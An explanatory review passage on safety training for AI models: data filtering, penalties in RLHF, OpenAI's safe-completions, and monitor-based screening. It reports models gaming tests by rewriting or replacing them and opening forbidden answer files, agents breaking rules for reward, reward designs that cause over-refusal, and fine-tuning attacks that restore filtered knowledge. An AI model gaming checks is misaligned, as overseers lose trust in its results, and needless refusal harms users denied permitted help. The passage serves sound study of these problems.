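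O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, but the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text.

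This resistance is modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker with the right data could continue the attack for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting such data may be the harder part, since the set of papers and questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models did well. An assistant with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what its training data left out, as ChatGPT did when it found Novak's old phone number. Circuit breaking helped against the supplied passages, but an attack that combined them with fine-tuning defeated every defence O'Brien's team tried.

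O'Brien and colleagues also tested an unusual form of repair, rewriting the biology papers so that their technical content was false. Training on these papers didn't reliably improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Image models trained only on safe pictures

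Filtering works less well when a model can assemble the unwanted content from harmless parts. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on picture sets that differed in size and share of unsafe images. A classifier had labelled each picture using categories such as violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 attempts to get an unsafe picture.

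The share of unsafe outputs rose with the share of unsafe training images, from 16.6% with no unsafe images to 20.6% with 1.2%, 25.5% with 5% and 26.4% with 9.6%. For the 1,000 harmless prompts, it stayed around 1% regardless of the training data. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

The proportion of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a set of 8 million and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. Removing a fixed number of unsafe images therefore can't keep the rate of unsafe outputs down as a dataset grows.

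The 16.6% rate from the model with no unsafe training images may have been due to unsafe images that the classifier missed. To check, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four different classifiers all classified as safe, which removed another 14.7% of the images. The rate fell only to 13.6%. Most of the training images had come from other image generators, so the researchers also tried real photographs and artwork from the web that had passed the original filter. With these, the rate was 23.1%.

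Filtering had the most effect on categories that depend on specific visual detail. Unsafe outputs with nudity or sexual content rose consistently with the share of unsafe training images, but those with hate or self-harm did not. The most likely explanation is that the model combines safe elements into unsafe scenes. A model that has learned to draw knives, people and red paint has most of what it needs to draw a stabbing. Similarly, a language model can insult someone with ordinary words, but it can't easily work out an obscure laboratory result from general knowledge.

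Later training also undid part of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe. The unsafe share rose for every model. It rose most, from 16.6% to 25.3%, for the model trained on the cleanest of the large datasets. The gap between this model's rate and the higher rate of the model with the most unsafe training data shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The researchers think fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning didn't bring back the missing biology knowledge, possibly because improving a model's writing doesn't supply facts it lacks.

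### Ignorance and recognition

*Deep Ignorance* and *Safety Pretraining* seem to disagree about whether filtering makes language models safer. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not against tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A model can agree to a harmful request without having been trained on any particular documents.

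They tested this idea on two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered model was only slightly better than the unfiltered one at resisting fine-tuning on harmful replies. It was much easier to break with a prompt that contained examples of an assistant complying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

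Some exposure to unsafe data can even help when the concern is a model's tendencies. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text grew, the models became better at telling toxic text from harmless text. Simple probes of their internal activations also separated the two more accurately.

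Developers can act on a clearer internal signal. Li and colleagues used the probes to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to toxicity, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction while the model generated text. The table compares a model trained on clean text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Scores range from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less toxic output.

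| Method applied after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was initially more toxic than the clean model, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering barely reduced its ability to predict ordinary text. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered clean model.

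The result depends on someone applying the steering. A company that runs its own model can keep the steering on at all times. If the company releases the weights, users can leave the steering out and get a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text.

Removing information about a hazard can therefore make a model worse at recognizing it. A model trained without information about nerve agents can't explain how to make one, but it may also fail to recognize that a request for certain ingredients is suspicious, and it could still follow instructions that a user pastes in. A developer might limit dangerous knowledge and preserve some ability to recognize the hazard by dropping documents with technical detail while keeping, or rewriting, general accounts of what these weapons are and why people restrict them. *Safety Pretraining* rewrote data in roughly this way, but its tests measured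 whether models complied with harmful requests, not how much dangerous knowledge they had.

Few groups can test such combinations, because each data mix requires training a model from scratch. The computing contract for pretraining the *Deep Ignorance* models was worth $476,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists cost, errors and slow feedback as the main obstacles to this kind of research. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use.

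### Fine-tuning on outputs that passed a check

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on outputs that passed a check, as in the rejection sampling described earlier. The outputs can come from the model itself or from a stronger one. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. Screening applies the same kind of filter during reinforcement learning.

For maths and code, the checker usually looks only at the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. An output can pass by solving the problem or by cheating, and the filter can increase the share of cheats. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does. If half of its honest attempts pass, cheats make up 2% of the surviving examples. On hard problems, where only 5% of honest attempts pass, cheats make up 17%. Such errors can compound if developers repeat the procedure, as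 in the retraining loop described earlier.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which researchers can count cheats exactly. The model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

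Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test without being asked.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several smaller models on these examples, then trained them by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the test. After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated, so a safety check at that point would have found little. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. In a final test, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles. Without the fine-tuning, it did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning.

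Not every model reacted this way. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, and some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had been trained on too few cheats by fine-tuning three of them on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models fine-tuned on more cheats started cheating earlier. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time regardless of the share of cheats in its data, while the other two cheated least when the share was 5%.

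The habit also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models Python problems from HumanEval, showing them some of the tests and hiding the rest. Another language model then checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as copying the expected answers into the code. It flagged 3% of such solutions from Qwen2.5-7B before any of this training and 38% after reinforcement learning. The model cheated differently than it had on the puzzles, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to aim to pass the test.

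### Clean filtering, penalties and prompts compared

Khalifa and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. All four brought the cheating rate below 20%, but they differed in how well the model still solved the puzzles.

Clean filtering worked best. It removed every cheat from the fine-tuning examples and left the reinforcement learning unchanged. The cheating rate stayed close to zero, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy.

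The next experiment penalized cheating during reinforcement learning. An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failure 0 and a cheat 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties reduced cheating more, and the model's honest performance kept improving. The largest penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. But even with p = 0.75, a cheat earned 0.25 and an honest failure 0, so cheating still earned more on puzzles the model couldn't solve. With p = 1, the two rewards would have been equal.

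Prompts that forbade changes to the test stopped the cheating fastest, but they also made the model much worse at solving puzzles. With the stricter wording, it stopped solving them altogether, and with the milder wording it solved about 40%.

The fourth remedy, inoculation prompting, does the reverse. During training, the prompt tells the model to exploit the loophole, and developers later remove that instruction. It works somewhat like a "bad" label, since the model learns to connect cheating with an instruction that users won't give. Cheating almost disappeared without the instruction, but honest performance dropped early in training and recovered only partly.

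The remedies also need different information. Clean filtering requires a reliable way to tell real solutions from cheats, but only once, for a fixed set of examples. This is easy for arithmetic puzzles, but for a large software project, someone would have to check whether each program works as intended, which is what the tests were supposed to do. The penalty in this task only requires software that detects when the model has edited a file it shouldn't have, but it must run on every attempt throughout training.

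Clean examples also can't prevent a model from finding a loophole on its own. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning, and two learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, cheated on about 60% of puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

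## Penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The fixed penalty for cheating in the Countdown-Code experiments relied on software that could detect exactly when a model had edited the wrong file. It is harder to set a penalty for an unsafe reply from a chat assistant, because a scorer has to judge how dangerous the reply is, and developers have to decide how much helpfulness to give up to avoid that danger.

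They make this trade in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described earlier.

### Penalizing drift and penalizing harm

The usual RLHF objective is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. For a single reply y to a prompt x, the score is

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

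The second term compares two probabilities, regardless of what the reply contains. Suppose the reference model gives Fernando's number in 5% of its drafts about the pharmacy, and says it doesn't have the pharmacy's number in 1%. If training raises the share of drafts that say the number is missing to 20%, each of them incurs a penalty of β × ln 20, or about 3β. A draft with Fernando's number incurs no penalty as long as the model keeps writing it 5% of the time. The drift penalty keeps the text natural and limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward, but it preserves the reference model's unwanted behavior as well as its good behavior.

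A penalty on unsafe content belongs inside the reward r. If r is helpfulness minus λ for an unsafe reply, the ideal model multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply against an equally helpful safe one by exp(−λ/β). With λ = 0.5, that factor is 0.007 when β = 0.1 and 0.37 when β = 0.5. Raising β to keep the model's writing natural therefore also weakens the effect of the safety penalty, even if λ stays the same.

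### Subtracting a fixed price

Suppose a user makes a dual-use request, such as a chemistry question whose answer has both legitimate and dangerous uses. One scorer rates each possible reply for helpfulness (h) and another rates it for safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The simplest way to combine the scores is h − λ(1 − s). The last column of the table shows the product h × s, an alternative without λ.

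| Reply | h | s | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| High-level | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The fully detailed reply scores highest when λ is below about 0.17. The borderline reply scores highest from there up to λ = 0.5, including at λ = 0.2. It ties with the high-level reply at 0.5, and above that the high-level reply scores highest. The refusal never scores highest, because the high-level reply is just as safe and more helpful.

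The right λ differs between prompts. If the high-level reply were worth only 0.5 to the user, λ would have to exceed 1 for that reply to score higher than the borderline one.

A fixed penalty can work very well when software can verify violations. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained an agent on tasks in which breaking the rules could be advantageous, though there was always a permitted solution. Before training, the agent completed its task safely under restricted permissions in 72.9% of attempts. Training on task reward alone lowered that rate to 25.0%, even though the agent's instructions included the rules. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every attempt that broke a rule raised the rate to 91.7%. The agent still used extra resources when its permissions allowed them, so it hadn't just learned to avoid anything that was sometimes forbidden.

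### Adjusting the price to meet a limit

The Lagrangian method spares developers from guessing λ. They choose a limit on the average violation, and the algorithm raises λ when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model has room to spare:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average violation − limit)),

where η is a step size. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, uses such a constraint to train language models, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) note in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

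In the four-reply example, let the violation be 1 − s, the limit 0.1 and η 0.5, and suppose the model always learns whichever reply scores highest. At λ = 0 it writes the fully detailed reply, whose violation of 1 raises λ to 0.45. The borderline reply then scores highest, and its violation of 0.4 raises λ to 0.60. The high-level reply scores highest next, and its violation of 0 lowers λ by 0.05 a round until λ is back at 0.45 and the borderline reply returns. From then on the model writes the borderline reply in one round out of four, and its average violation is exactly 0.1. Smaller steps and a drift penalty would make the mixture of replies steadier.

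A limit on the average violation doesn't protect any particular user. A model that gives full detail 10% of the time has the same average violation as one that gives the borderline reply 25% of the time, if both otherwise give the high-level reply. What the limit allows also depends on the mix of training prompts. If half of the prompts are harmless and never lead to violations, the same limit allows borderline replies to half of the others.

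### Multiplying by a safety score

Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives the high-level reply the highest score, 0.70, against 0.54 for the borderline reply and 0 for the fully detailed one, however helpful it is. The formula has no λ, but developers still set the strength of the penalty when they decide how quickly the safety score falls as replies become less safe. The borderline reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and the high-level reply 0.7, so the borderline reply would rank first with any safety score above 0.78. A more lenient scorer that gave it 0.8 for safety would raise its overall score to 0.72.

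The ideal model also doesn't always write the reply with the highest reward, because the drift penalty still applies. With β = 0.1, the product multiplies the reference model's ratio of high-level to borderline replies by about five. If the reference model wrote the borderline reply ten times as often as the high-level one, the trained model would still write it about twice as often.

When the reward is a product, a refusal that helps nobody has h = 0 and therefore scores 0, the same as dangerous instructions. If a request has no safe answer, the reward does not favor refusing over complying unless some refusals count as helpful.

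*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) avoids this problem by training refusals separately. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, it multiplies two scores. The first measures how fully the agent completed the task. The second is 1 if no forbidden event occurred at any step and 0 otherwise. An agent that abandons a harmless task because of a hazard on the screen loses credit for completion, and one that finishes after triggering the hazard scores 0. Harmful requests have no legitimate completion, so the agent learns from examples to refuse them.

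### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI addresses the problem by rewarding good refusals. Its earlier models, such as o3, learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked o3 for the same technical information about fireworks in two different wordings. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded malicious.

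Safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. In its first stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then chooses among a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe answers, and the new model learns from the rest. The training examples leave out the policy text, so the new model has to learn to recall and apply the policy without seeing it.

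In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, two reward models each score the final reply from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a mild or borderline one. The helpfulness score is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining the refusal and suggesting something useful. The reward is the product of the two scores.

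OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit activity. The old policy required the model to refuse requests for instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the reply would meaningfully help someone cause harm. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but it should refuse to give even general information if a user states a clear intent to do harm.

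### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept the architecture and the rest of the training the same. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the replies.

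In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The graders rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe replies. In the controlled pair, safe-completions brought small gains on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point on malicious ones. A bare refusal gets 1, safety advice gets 2 and useful alternatives get 3, so the model could gain a point or two on malicious prompts by refusing more constructively. Such refusals may well be better for users, but the training also rewarded them.

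When the models did break the policy, replies from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The difference was similar in the controlled pair, although the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of low severity.

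They also asked people to compare pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which reply.

| Human judgment | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

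The controlled experiment is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole. It can't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the two versions also learned from different examples and different definitions of success. A third version trained on h − λ(1 − s), with the same two scorers, would have tested the formula itself.

### Later OpenAI models

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), all of the GPT-5 models use safe-completions. OpenAI credits the method with significantly improving how the faster chat model handles illicit requests. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content violations to be of low severity.

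OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra uses "Safe Completions" as a section heading and the safe completion rate as its main safety metric. OpenAI clearly still uses the idea, but it may have changed the reward formula, since the metric measures whether replies and actions comply with policy and a model trained on a different reward could also score well.

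OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. This seems to conflict with SecureBio's finding, described earlier, that Astra refused more benign biology requests than its predecessor. OpenAI tested Astra without the surrounding filters, while SecureBio left the safeguards on, so the extra refusals may come from the filters.

Plain refusals also remain important. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, after it noticed weaker resistance to jailbreaks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests on one biosecurity test when the biology classifiers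 were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

### How rewards cause over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts as they become better at resisting harmful ones.

Sometimes the reward directly favours refusing. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a deliberately lopsided reward for questions about images:

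| Type of prompt | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A model trained on this reward should refuse every ambiguous prompt. It should also refuse any prompt whose estimated chance of being risky is more than one in three, because wrongly answering a risky prompt loses twice as much reward as wrongly refusing a benign one.

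A revised reward gives −0.2 for refusing an ambiguous prompt and +0.5 for answering it, which removes the most obvious incentive to refuse. For a prompt that is either risky or benign, however, the break-even point moves only from 33% to 36%. The revision also rewards covering the content of a reference answer, which could shift the balance further.

Over-refusal can also arise when the other sampled replies are poor. Many systems sample a group of replies to the same prompt and make those that score above the group's average more likely. In an example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compared four replies to a harmless request. An answer based on the user's files scored 2.5, a refusal scored 2.0, and two answers that ignored the files scored lower. The refusal was above average, so training would reinforce it.

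False alarms have a similar effect. In the four-reply example, suppose the safety scorer wrongly gives the high-level reply 0.4. Its product falls to 0.28, below the refusal's 0.30. With subtraction and λ = 0.5, the reply would score 0.40 and still rank first.

One remedy for excessive refusal is to reward answering explicitly. The reward in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 0.5 for a safe reply to a sensitive prompt and another 1.0 if the reply answers the question. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless prompts. When this penalty weighed about as much as the safety reward, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The final version gives safety much more weight. An added reward for short conversations had also discouraged the model from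 asking what the user meant, which is often the best response to an ambiguous request.

*AUDITPLAN* (2026) makes the model commit to a plan before it answers, and rewards a safe answer with +2.0 only if the plan is correct. A safe answer with a wrong plan gets −0.5, so refusing everything without recognizing the threat is penalized. Oddly, this part of the reward gives an unsafe answer with a wrong plan 0, which is better than −0.5. The full reward includes a separate safety term that may correct this.

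### Crowding at the boundary

A model that is rewarded for detail and penalized only past a safety limit should learn to write right up to that limit. Suppose a reply's level of detail runs from 0 to 1, its helpfulness equals its level of detail, and its reward is its helpfulness multiplied by a safety score. If the safety score is 1 up to a level of 0.6 and then falls steadily to 0 at a level of 1, the reward is highest at exactly 0.6. If the safety score fell half as fast, the reward would be highest at 0.7, which is over the limit.

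When replies crowd near the limit, small errors in the scorer become more serious. Suppose the scorer sets the limit at 0.65 when the policy's limit is 0.6. If replies were spread evenly over the whole range, 5% of them would fall between the two. But after training, most replies might be at 0.65, and these would all break the policy. The drift penalty spreads replies out somewhat. Developers can also lower the safety score before a reply reaches the true limit, though this makes replies somewhat less helpful.

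The evidence from real assistants is only indirect. Yuan and colleagues found that the violations of safe-completion models were mostly mild, which fits the idea that replies go just past a limit. The slightly higher failure rate on malicious requests about illicit activity fits too. But a model that had learned only to give less detail would also make milder mistakes.

### When the penalty drowns out helpfulness

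A very large penalty can stop a model from learning to be helpful. Suppose the four replies in the table form one group. With λ = 1, the high-level reply scores 0.33 above the group's average and the refusal 0.08 below it, so training favours the high-level reply and discourages the refusal. With λ = 10, they score 3.5 and 3.1 above average, so training reinforces the refusal almost as strongly as the high-level reply. If the model ends up writing only refusals, every reply in a group scores 0.3, and the algorithm can't learn from the group because no reply scores better than another.

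If all four replies in a group are completely unsafe, multiplying helpfulness by safety gives each a score of 0, and the model learns nothing about either from that group. Subtracting a penalty lowers all four scores by the same amount, so training favours the most helpful unsafe reply. Partial safety scores, like OpenAI's, help because they distinguish bad replies from slightly better ones.

Long tasks make zero scores more common. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 5% chance of a forbidden event. Under the all-or-nothing rule in *Beyond Task Completion*, about 92% of its attempts would score 0, and a score of 0 wouldn't show which step went wrong.

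A strong safety reward can also suppress behaviour that developers want to keep. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents, subtracts 0.6 when the final response contains no reasoning, because a model might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety requirements.

### When a fixed penalty improves accuracy

A penalty can help even when the aim is only to imitate data. In *When do explicit penalties improve flow matching?*, Kunkel, González-Sanz and Langer (2026) analysed this for flow matching, which trains a generator to turn random noise gradually into realistic data. They assume that all real data satisfy a known constraint, such as a physical law, and that developers penalize generated outputs that violate it.

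For a simple generator that learns only where to centre its outputs, they prove that the penalty improves accuracy exactly when

increase in squared bias < (reduction in variance) / n,

where n is the number of training examples. Variance is the error that comes from having a limited sample, and bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the penalty adds 0.01 to the squared bias and the reduction in variance is 2. The penalty helps with fewer than 200 examples and does harm with more. With enough data, any fixed penalty that adds bias eventually makes the generator less accurate.

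Penalizing violations of a true constraint can add bias when the generator is too simple to match the data exactly. Its closest fit may violate the constraint slightly, and the penalty then pushes the generator towards outputs that satisfy the constraint but resemble the data less. For example, if the real data are spread along a line, a generator can satisfy the constraint perfectly by placing every output at one point on that line.

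A small enough penalty usually helps at any fixed sample size, because its benefit grows in proportion to its strength, while the squared bias it adds grows with the square of its strength. Kunkel and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of slightly more complex generators.

The theorem doesn't cover RLHF, which is meant to change a model's behaviour rather than reproduce its training data. Still, it gives a precise reason not to treat the share of outputs that satisfy a constraint as a measure of overall quality.

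### Writing new penalties during training

The Lagrangian method changes the weight of the penalty for a violation that developers have already defined. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method that keeps this weight fixed and adds new violations to penalize. It targets reward hacking, here meaning that a model raises its reward without improving its replies.

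Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their rewards and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the habit in replies to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the list, and the reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply).

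The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling patients and writing stories. They used outside benchmarks to check whether quality really improved.

| Task and training | Reward model's score, late in training | Benchmark, best | Benchmark, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
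| Counselling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Training on the reward model alone produced higher rewards but worse replies. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" does no harm, so a checker that judges replies one at a time would have no reason to flag it. Dynalize can find such patterns because it compares replies to different prompts. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the faults that Dynalize found, but this didn't prevent reward hacking.

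These faults mostly concerned style and quality, and the method is less suited to rare dangers. If one reply in 1,000 contained dangerous instructions, the chance of finding two such replies in a sample of 32 would be about 0.05%, or about 2% over the 40 samples in a full training run. A separate safety checker that examines every reply would be much more likely to catch them.

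## Dropping or penalizing flagged samples during reinforcement learning

The penalties in the previous section lower the reward of a flagged reply but keep the reply in training, while screening leaves it out of the training update. Either way the reply brings little or no reward, but the two methods have different effects on what the model learns.

### One group of four answers

Most open reasoning models learn from automatically checked rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, popularized this approach together with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO uses the group comparison described in the previous section and gives each answer an advantage:

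advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers a programming problem four times. One answer cheats by replacing the tests with its own, one is correct and two are wrong. Each answer earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if the code passes the tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used this reward for its coding task. The table gives the advantages before they are divided by the standard deviation, because dividing rescales each column without changing any signs.

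| Answer | Original reward | No intervention | Screening | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 3.5 | +1.5 | left out | −0.75 |
| Correct | 3.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.25 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

With no intervention, the group's average reward is 2, and training encourages the cheat as much as the correct answer. Screening removes the cheat before computing the average, which falls to 1.5, so training neither encourages nor discourages the cheat. The penalty reduces the cheat's reward to 0.5 and the average to 1.25, which gives the cheat a negative advantage, so training discourages it.

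How strongly the penalty discourages cheating depends on the other answers in the group. If the other three are all wrong, a penalty of 3 leaves all four answers with 0.5 points, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A penalty of 4 would give the cheating answer −0.5 points and an advantage of −0.75.

Mistakes by the checker also matter more under a penalty. Suppose the checker misses the cheat and flags the correct answer. Under screening, the cheat gets +2.0 and the correct answer has no effect. Under a penalty of 3, the cheat gets +2.25 and the correct answer gets −0.75, so training discourages the only good answer in the group.

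### The December 2025 experiments

In a first set of experiments, published in December 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps without intervention, it cheated in about 79% of them.

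With a perfect checker, the cheating rate after training was about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected.

They then weakened the checker by flipping 10% or 30% of its verdicts at random, and also tried a probe and a language-model judge. Penalties suppressed cheating more than screening did, but they also reduced coding ability more. At the same checker accuracy, screened models had an average solve rate 2.3 percentage points higher than penalized models (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. With only three runs per setting, these counts are weak evidence alone, but they fit the arithmetic of the four answers.

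Another weakness of screening is that when the checker flags many answers, the cheats it misses make up a larger share of what remains. Suppose the checker misses six cheats in a batch of 256 answers, or about 2%. If it screens out 192 other answers, those six make up 9% of the remainder, and they have high rewards while most of the remaining answers are wrong. In one December run, the share of answers screened out grew to more than half, and cheating then took over within a few steps.

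### Why related behaviour survives screening

Screening with a perfect checker still left some cheating because an answer counted as a cheat only if it replaced the tests and its code failed the real ones. An answer that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training with its full reward.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem, as in these experiments. Eight replace the tests and eight don't, and half of each set solve the problem. With a penalty of 3 points, the four answers that replace the tests without solving the problem get 0.5 points each, the same as an ordinary wrong answer. Both sets then average 2 points, so replacing the tests brings no benefit.

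Screening removes the four cheats, so the only remaining answers that replace the tests are the four correct ones. These average 3.5 points, while the other eight answers still average 2. Because the failures are gone from the data, replacing the tests now seems to go with success. Training therefore encourages the habit, which produces cheats on harder problems.

In later experiments, Wong and colleagues repeated perfect screening with ten random seeds and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. The model started cheating in four of the ten runs, even though no cheat ever contributed to the reward signal.

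Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found a similar weakness on another task. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles and told it not to open a file containing the answer. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Removing those attempts from training prevented this in only one of three runs. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward stopped the model from opening the file, and by the end it solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

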